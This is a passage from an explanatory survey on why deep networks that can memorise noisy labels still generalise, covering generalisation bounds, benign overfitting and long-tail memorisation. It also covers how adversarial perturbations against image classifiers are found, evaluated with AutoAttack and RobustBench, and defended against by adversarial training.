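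They also measured how strongly each training example influenced the loss later in training. On real data only some examples had a large influence, while on random data nearly all did. Enlarging the training set slowed learning much more for random data than for real data, where a new example often repeats information from earlier ones.

The order of learning is clearest when only some labels are wrong. Arpit and colleagues randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. During this decline, the boundaries between classes also became more complex, and a tiny change to the pixels could move more of the images into another class.

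The share of labels that stay correct may explain why networks learn patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Redrawing 80% of CIFAR-10's labels at random leaves about 28% of the cat pictures labelled "cat", because some of the new labels happen to be right. Each of the other nine labels appears on only about 8% of the cat pictures. Early in training, the updates from the correctly labelled cats reinforce one another, while those from the mislabelled cats push the network towards nine different labels.

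Labels that are always wrong have a different effect from random ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every MNIST label with one of the nine incorrect digits. Their fully connected network then classified only 0.5% of test images correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Its predictions still carried information about the true digit, because the network could learn from the training data which label each digit never receives.

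### What the hidden layers retain

Fitting wrong labels lowers a network's test accuracy but may not destroy what the network learned earlier. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that classifies images from a hidden layer's output. For each class, the probe finds the main directions in which the layer's outputs vary across the training images with that label. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's output. The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network.

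The table compares the network's test accuracy with that of the probe on its best layer, in percent. The columns show the share of labels redrawn at random.

| Network and data | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 |
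| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 |

The probe improved on the network in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was ResNet-18 with 20% of labels redrawn. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which favours the probe slightly.

A control experiment weakens the conclusion further. The same probe, applied to an untrained network with random weights, also outperformed the trained network's output except when few labels were wrong. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the probe, which averages out many wrong labels by summarising each class over thousands of images. At least one trained layer usually still did better than the untrained ones, so training on corrupted labels added something useful.

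In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the accuracy of the network and the probe during training. In most networks, both rose together and peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell a long way, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less and levelled off higher. The accuracy of a logistic regression probe, trained on the corrupted labels, often declined along with the network's. This suggests that the damage lies partly in how the final layer uses the features, and less in the features themselves.

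Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this by replacing the last layer's weights with a single direction for each class, computed from the layer's outputs and the corrupted labels. In most cases test accuracy rose without further training. ResNet-18 was again an exception. Probes on its later layers did no better than the network, and the best probes were on early layers, where probes had done well even before training.

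It is still unclear where in a network memorisation takes place. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes evidence pointing to the last few layers, but also newer experiments by Maini and colleagues in which layers throughout the network contribute.

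## Why networks that can memorise still generalise

The random-label experiment showed that what an architecture can fit is not enough to explain why it generalises. Theorists began studying the particular network that training produces, why gradient descent reaches that network rather than others that also fit the data, and the data themselves.

### Margins and norms

A network's margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A network with large margins and a small Lipschitz constant separates the classes without abrupt changes in its output, which is one way to make "simple" precise. Leaving out logarithms, several bounds take the form

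test error ≤ (share of training images with margin below γ) + C · B · M · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_d‖ / (γ√n).

Here n is the number of training images, C is a constant, B is the length of the largest input and ‖W_k‖ is the Lipschitz constant of layer k. M grows with the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values. Unlike VC dimension, this bound depends on the learned weights.

A useful bound should also shrink as the training set grows, since test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this for five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST. They updated the weights after each image and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With n training images, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved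 further and the layer norms rose with more data. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 but makes the bounds at least 6.6 times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a good explanation of generalisation shouldn't depend so heavily on batch size.

### Counting the bits in a network

Another family of bounds asks how briefly one can describe the trained network. Before seeing the data, assign every possible network h a probability P(h), called the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

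test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A coding scheme fixed in advance provides such a prior. A network that takes K bits to write down gets a probability of about 2^(−K), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69K. Storing the small Inception network's 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each takes 53 million bits. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the square root is then about 19, which is too large to be useful because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.5 would require a description of about 4.5 kilobytes.

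Random labels prevent such compression. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces the list must contain nearly as many. The square root is then at least about 1.07, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, found in experiments that the more a network overfitted, the more bits its description needed.

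PAC-Bayes bounds save further bits by describing a whole range of good networks, Q, instead of a single one:

average test error over Q ≤ average training error over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q narrows down the prior P. If the prior for one weight is uniform between 0 and 1, and any value from 0.3 to 0.4 works equally well, specifying that range takes ln 10 nats, or about 3.3 bits. Specifying the weight to many decimal places would take far more.

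In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) looked for networks with very short descriptions. They confined training to a random low-dimensional slice of weight space, θ = θ₀ + Aw. The starting weights θ₀ and the matrix A do not depend on the data, so only the short list w needs describing. They rounded its entries to a few learned values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. The table shows the guaranteed error in percent (lower is better).

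| Guarantee | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of random guessing, for comparison | 90 | 90 | 90 | 99 | 99.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 46 | 91.6 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior chosen without the data | 11.6 | 32.8 | 58.2 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior learned from part of the data | 1.4 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 44.4 | 40.9 |

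The last row looks by far the most impressive but explains the least. To get these figures, Lotfi and colleagues first trained a prior on some of the training images and then used the rest to bound the error. They found that simply testing the prior on the remaining images, as with a validation set, gave guarantees about as good. The bound therefore shows that the network works, but not why the prior is good. Wilson, a co-author of that paper, later cited the 16.6% figure for CIFAR-10 to show how tight these bounds can be. The 58.2% figure is the relevant one for explaining why networks generalise. It is far better than guessing, but ordinary networks misclassify little more than a tenth of the test images.

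The bounds vary with factors that should affect generalisation. Shuffling the pixels of CIFAR-10 images made networks harder to compress and loosened the bounds. Pretraining tightened them, as did built-in rotation equivariance on rotated digits.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Most of these bounds rest on uniform convergence. They are proved by showing that training and test error are close for every function in some class at once, including the learned function. A smaller class gives a better bound, and much of the work since 2017 has been to find smaller classes.

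Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which even the smallest possible class is too large. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is pure noise, made up of D random numbers with variance 32/D each, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier is linear and learns by one gradient step from zero. Its weights become 2nu on the first part and the sum of yᵢ × noiseᵢ over the n training examples on the second.

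- **New input.** The first part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so it contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(n/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times n. The answer is nearly always right.
- **Training input.** The stored sum includes this input's own noise, which adds about 32y. The output is about 36y, so the classifier fits its training data with room to spare.
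- **Training input with its noise reversed.** The output is about 4y − 32y = −28y. The classifier gets every such input wrong.

Reversing the noise in the whole training set gives a dataset that is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small share of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function in the class. Each learned function fails on a different noise-reversed dataset, so the bound cannot exclude them all. It therefore has to cover a dataset on which some function with almost no test error has an error of 100%. If the learned functions all have a test error of at most ε, the tightest uniform bound on the gap between training and test error is still at least 1 − ε.

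Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even with as many as 60,000 of them, although its error on new random points fell steadily as the training set grew.

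In these examples the error on the bad dataset is higher than the true error, the opposite of overfitting. The argument might not apply to a bound that only limited how far test error can exceed training error. But the existing techniques bound the difference in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. Their result doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

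Compression may explain how Lotfi and colleagues got informative bounds. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights produces a different classifier, with very few parameters and a good guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that compressing a deep network does something similar by removing small irregularities that training picked up from individual examples. If so, a bound for the compressed network doesn't explain why the irregularities in the original do so little harm.

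### Hiding noise in weak directions

Linear regression gives an exact answer to that question. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many weight vectors θ fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest of them,

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists the labels. Nobody asked for the shortest solution. It follows from the algorithm, because each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. Such an unplanned preference is called implicit bias.

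Suppose 100 training examples each have one strong feature, of variance 1, which determines the true label, and 10,000 weak features that are randomly +0.01 or −0.01 and unrelated to the label. Each training label also contains a random error of +1 or −1. One weight on the strong feature cannot fit 100 unrelated errors, so the model has to use the weak features to fit them. To fit an error of 1 in one example, each weak feature contributes 0.0001, all with the same sign. On a new example the signs are random, so the 10,000 contributions mostly cancel, leaving about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The corrections for all 100 training errors together change the prediction by about 0.1, which adds about 0.01 to the squared error, compared with a noise variance of 1.

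The model fits the true signal almost entirely with the strong feature, because fitting it with the weak ones would require a weight vector with a much larger norm. The weight on the strong feature is about 0.99 instead of 1.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" describe what remains after the k strongest directions:

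r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both count directions, giving less weight to the weaker ones. If m equally strong directions remain, both equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

σ² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

to the expected squared error, provided that k* is well below n. In the example, r₀ is only 2, while r₁ and R₁ are both 10,000. That makes k* = 1 and gives 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating one weight, and the second is the cost of hiding the noise.

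These conditions are demanding. If each variance is half the one before, r_k is 2 for every k, so the noise cannot be spread thinly across many directions and overfitting substantially increases test error. Having just enough parameters to fit the data does not help either. With as many equally strong directions as examples, the added error stays at least a constant fraction of σ², however large n becomes. This accounts for "double descent", in which test error falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which it can just fit the data, and then falls again. Wilson reproduces the pattern in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model and traces descriptions of it back to at least 1989.

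The optimiser also matters, because popular ones such as Adam don't always prefer the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies solutions that minimise other norms. For N weak features of variance s², the ℓ2 condition is roughly s²N ≪ n ≪ N, which the example satisfies with 1 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000. In some settings Adam favours the solution with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, for which the first part of the condition becomes s²N² ≪ n. The guarantee then no longer applies to the example, where s²N² is 10,000. For the ℓ1 norm, earlier work had found benign overfitting with Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir prove that it can fail badly even with inputs as simple as random signs, where the added error grows at least in proportion to ln n with constant probability.

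It is unclear how much of this carries over to convolutional networks. A very wide network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights and has a huge number of features, and Bartlett and colleagues think slowly decaying variances may matter there too. But their theorem assumes statistically independent components, and these features are not independent. Barzilai and Shamir's theorems also assume independent coordinates. Bartlett and colleagues call the extension to deep networks an important open problem. Convolutional networks also learn their features, which a linear model does not do.

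The experiments also suggest that overfitting in real networks is only partly benign. Zhang and colleagues found that test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, whereas in the linear theory the damage from fitting such labels vanishes as the amount of data and the number of weak directions grow.

### Rare cases worth memorising

Even where benign overfitting occurs, it shows only that fitting noise can be harmless. Suitable methods that don't fit the noise do equally well under the same conditions, so the theory gives no reason to interpolate, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) does.

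His argument starts from the fact that a class like "bird" consists of many subclasses, such as different species seen from different angles, and that a large part of the data belongs to rare ones. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains a single picture of an odd-looking bird. It may be an outlier that will never recur, or it may represent a subclass that makes up 1/50,000 of all images. If it represents a subclass, memorising its label helps the learner classify future members. One picture isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the learner can only get this benefit by memorising outliers as well.

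In Feldman's model,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted),

where a "single example" is the only one of its subclass in the training set. If α is the frequency of a subclass, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

which is the average frequency of a subclass that has appeared exactly once. Feldman computed this for 50,000 subclasses and 50,000 examples, with the i-th commonest subclass having a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each unfitted single example then costs at least about 0.47/n in accuracy. About 17% of the examples are single, so a learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, so that is a large loss.

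The argument only partly covers wrong labels. If a mislabelled image has many correctly labelled relatives, the learner can infer the right label, and memorising the wrong one may reduce accuracy. Memorising a single example helps only if its label is more likely to be right than any other label. Feldman also assumes that getting one member of a subclass right helps with the rest.

To test the theory, one needs to measure memorisation. Feldman defines it for a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) as

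mem(i) = Pr[network predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, trained with i] − Pr[same, trained without i].

This equals the expected generalisation gap when averaged over examples and datasets. Computing it directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and compared those trained on a given image with the rest. Comparing the same networks also shows how much each training image affects each test image.

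About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, and many of these were outliers or mislabelled. Removing all of these memorised images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than average, as the theory predicts.

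The sharper prediction is that individual memorised images should help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of same-class images in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs covered 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of these depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images are obviously alike. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the affected images make up only 2.92% of the test set, so the mechanism leaves most of the networks' accuracy unexplained.

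Arpit and colleagues inferred from their experiments with dropout and other regularisers that memorisation isn't necessary for learning. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularised networks still memorised many random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer in their own experiments, their method failed to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation takes place in earlier layers.

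*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts its results as support. The survey cautions that the theoretical case for memorisation may not extend to more typical datasets. According to another review, *SoK* (2023), networks probably memorise all rare examples, but not every one noticeably affects a test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare features may also help a network handle new combinations of them.

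### Is there still a puzzle?

Wilson thinks it was never a mystery that networks that can memorise still generalise. He explains it by a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the model allows every possible solution but favours simpler ones. His main example is a polynomial that can also do both, which no one finds mysterious. It has a very high degree and a penalty of γ^j w_j² on the coefficient of x^j, with γ > 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x and 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. When the data lie on a line, the model fits a line. When they are pure noise, it uses the heavily penalised terms to fit them.

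Neural networks seem to have a similar preference. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks end up more compressible after training, though he calls the reason an open question. He doubts that generalisation depends on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, because full-batch gradient descent generalises almost as well, and in one experiment so did drawing weights at random until a network fit the data. His explanation is that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise occupy a far larger volume of weight space. When a trained network is compressible, the prior-based bound gives a guarantee on how well it generalises.

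Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that this argument changes the meaning of "simple". In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a class that can fit few labellings has a small generalisation gap whatever the data distribution. Wilson and others treat simplicity as a property of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem exists for this kind of simplicity. How simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, yet their VC dimension is infinite.

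The prior-based bound connects a single network's description length to its test error, so it looks like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound holds for any prior, including one that favours bizarre functions. The bound is low only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, and that depends on the data. They also argue that noise makes such guarantees useless for interpolating networks. If even the best classifier errs at a rate q, a network with no training error has a gap of at least q between training and test error, however much data it sees. But a guarantee of 10% error would still be informative when q is 10%, so noise doesn't make these guarantees useless.

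Both sides are partly right on the main point. Once someone has compressed a trained network to a few kilobytes, the bound applies without assuming that the world is simple. It needs only a prior fixed in advance and training images drawn independently from the same source as the test images. But it doesn't explain why training on photographs produces networks that compress so well. To explain that, Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the structure in real data, and Wilson to evidence that real data favour short descriptions. Those are empirical claims, and much of the explanation depends on them.

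Explanations of why networks generalise may not hold for every kind of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues in which the simplicity bias of ReLU networks was close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data. They also discuss a proposal by Batterman and Woodward that deep networks succeed on photographs because they are good at finding the particular statistical regularities that photographs have. Such an explanation would be specific to images and would have to describe those regularities.

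Simon and colleagues prefer average-case predictions to worst-case bounds, and call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier shows the appeal of this approach. No uniform bound can explain its success, but a few lines of arithmetic show that its output on a typical new input is 4y plus noise of known size. The reversed dataset that makes the bound useless hardly matters when predicting typical behaviour.

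Simon and colleagues think such a theory is possible, and cite as evidence simplified networks that can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width, and empirical laws that relate performance to the amount of data and computation. They want the theory to cover hidden representations and final weights as well as accuracy, but accept that it will fail in many small or specially constructed cases. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is less confident in a single theory and treats deep learning theory as a set of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions.

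An average-case calculation also needs a description of the data it averages over. Nagarajan and Kolter chose the distribution themselves in the linear example, but Simon and colleagues concede that no simple description of real data exists yet.

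## How adversarial perturbations are found, measured and trained against

Even networks that do well on typical images have adversarial examples. Attackers usually find them using gradients, as in training, but they change the image's pixels instead of the network's weights.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

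minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

When the classifier is a deep network, this problem is too hard to solve exactly. They instead used a standard optimiser to minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), and adjusted c until the change r was only just large enough to produce the label l.

The search succeeded for every image tested, on every network. For AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, the typical change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 levels used to store each colour value. In the published examples, AlexNet classified every altered picture as an ostrich.

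On MNIST digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced a small fully connected network's accuracy to zero. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size, since random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of the classifications correct.

The altered images also fooled networks other than the one under attack. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Changes that only just fooled a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. An attacker who cannot inspect a network can therefore attack a substitute and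 reuse the altered images. This is called a "black-box" attack, while in a "white-box" attack the attacker knows the network's weights.

### One step along the gradient

The original search was too slow to repeat for every image during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

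loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th pixel value. If no value may change by more than ε, each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best step is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g),

which raises the estimated loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Suppose an image has three values with slopes 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1. The attack adds 0.1 to the first value, subtracts 0.1 from the second and adds 0.1 to the third, for an estimated rise of 0.08. All three values change equally because an ℓ∞ budget limits each one separately. An ℓ2 budget limits the total, so the best step is then proportional to g itself.

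This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A perturbation of this size would be large for photographs, but MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

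### Many small steps

The linear estimate becomes less accurate further from the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(g)).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, so a pixel value originally at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the search starts at 100 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, four steps take the value to 108, and the projection cancels the fifth. In practice the search starts from a random point within the budget.

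Gradient searches for harmful rotations often stop at low peaks in the loss, and PGD might do the same. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses.

The number of attack steps still affects the measured accuracy. A network trained to resist PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. Its accuracy was 64.2% on images made by attacking a separately trained copy with seven steps.

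### Why early defences looked sound

When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. Robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the defence, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

Many early defences disrupted the search without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers say that such defences have "obfuscated gradients". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three types:

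- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the input or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence passes the image through many rounds of computation, which makes the gradient enormous or almost zero.

An attacker can often get round these obstacles, for example by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function or averaging the gradient over many random draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

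Even an ordinary softmax can hide the gradient. Suppose the correct class scores 3 and the only other class scores 1, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the predicted class unchanged but pushes the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The loss and its gradient become zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 81.3%. The network still classified 79.7% of images correctly under a PGD attack with the usual loss, but only 41.2% when the loss did not depend on the scale of the scores. The network's designers had avoided this mistake and reported 43.2% accuracy under attack.

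### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To make tests harder to pass by accident, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every network. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses the scale-free loss to aim at each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the network's scores, so obfuscated gradients do not affect it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

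Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published networks that make no random choices. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. Robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 64.3% to zero on one MNIST network. Using different attacks was important, because on another network FAB found no adversarial examples while Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.4%. Networks trained with PGD had much smaller drops. The published version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

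AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. On RobustBench, it is meant to complement adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the usual warning signs, so a checklist of those signs is no substitute for stronger attacks. Ruling out every attack within the budget requires a mathematical proof.

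### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging version an attack can find. In place of the ordinary average loss, it minimises

(1/m) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ).

The attacker solves the inner maximisation over δ, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over the weights θ. If the loss were near zero for every allowed δ, no attack within the budget could succeed on the training images.

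In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, giving equal weight to clean images and images altered by their one-step attack. This cut the error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training gives no protection against PGD when the allowed perturbations are large. A single step produces a narrow set of altered images, and the network learns to handle only those.

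They therefore ran PGD on every batch and updated the weights on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, supports this method when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Under those conditions, a step that lowers the loss on the altered image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU has a corner and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

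Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Ordinary training only has to put each image on the correct side of a class boundary, whereas adversarial training has to do so for a whole box of images around each image. Some small networks that could learn from clean images gave every image the same label under PGD training.

### Current results

Synthetic images have contributed much to recent progress on CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real images and images from a generative model. Under a PGD attack, robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%. A larger transformer, trained for longer, gave their best result.

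Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also used synthetic images, with a convolutional network called WideResNet-94-16. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that MeanSparse, a method that adjusts a network after training, has since produced the top RobustBench entries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Bunzel surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, the newest entry was from 2024.

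The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |
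| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L, a transformer | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The figures for ConvNeXt-L and the unmodified Swin-L come from a sample of 1,000 images and have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The small differences between the two versions of Swin-L therefore mean little.

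### The cost in computing and clean accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation when training against a ten-step attack. Using extra data adds to the computation. Their best network trained on 300 million different synthetic images, for a dataset with only 50,000 real training images, and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues trained their best network for 10,000 passes on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At their reported speed, this takes about 43 hours if one pass means 50,000 images.

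Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but rarely how much the defence reduced it. Bunzel calculated this for 184 of the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench by comparing them with standard networks of the same or similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, at the budgets in the table. It was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 3.5 on CIFAR-10 under a weaker attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These averages are approximate because about half the comparisons use a related design, where Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one.

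Someone choosing a network for practical use would also compare the most robust network with the best standard one. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images and the best standard network 0.5%. On ImageNet, the error rates are 21.2% and 9%. Adversarial training accounts for only part of these larger gaps, because the networks also differ in design and training data.

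### What more computing would achieve

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found that more compute improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. They also struggled to reproduce some leading methods exactly.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one of these takes the form

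loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that limit would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

The forecast extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes that methods stay the same. It therefore supports the claim that scaling present methods is impractical more strongly than the claim that robust accuracy can never exceed 90%.

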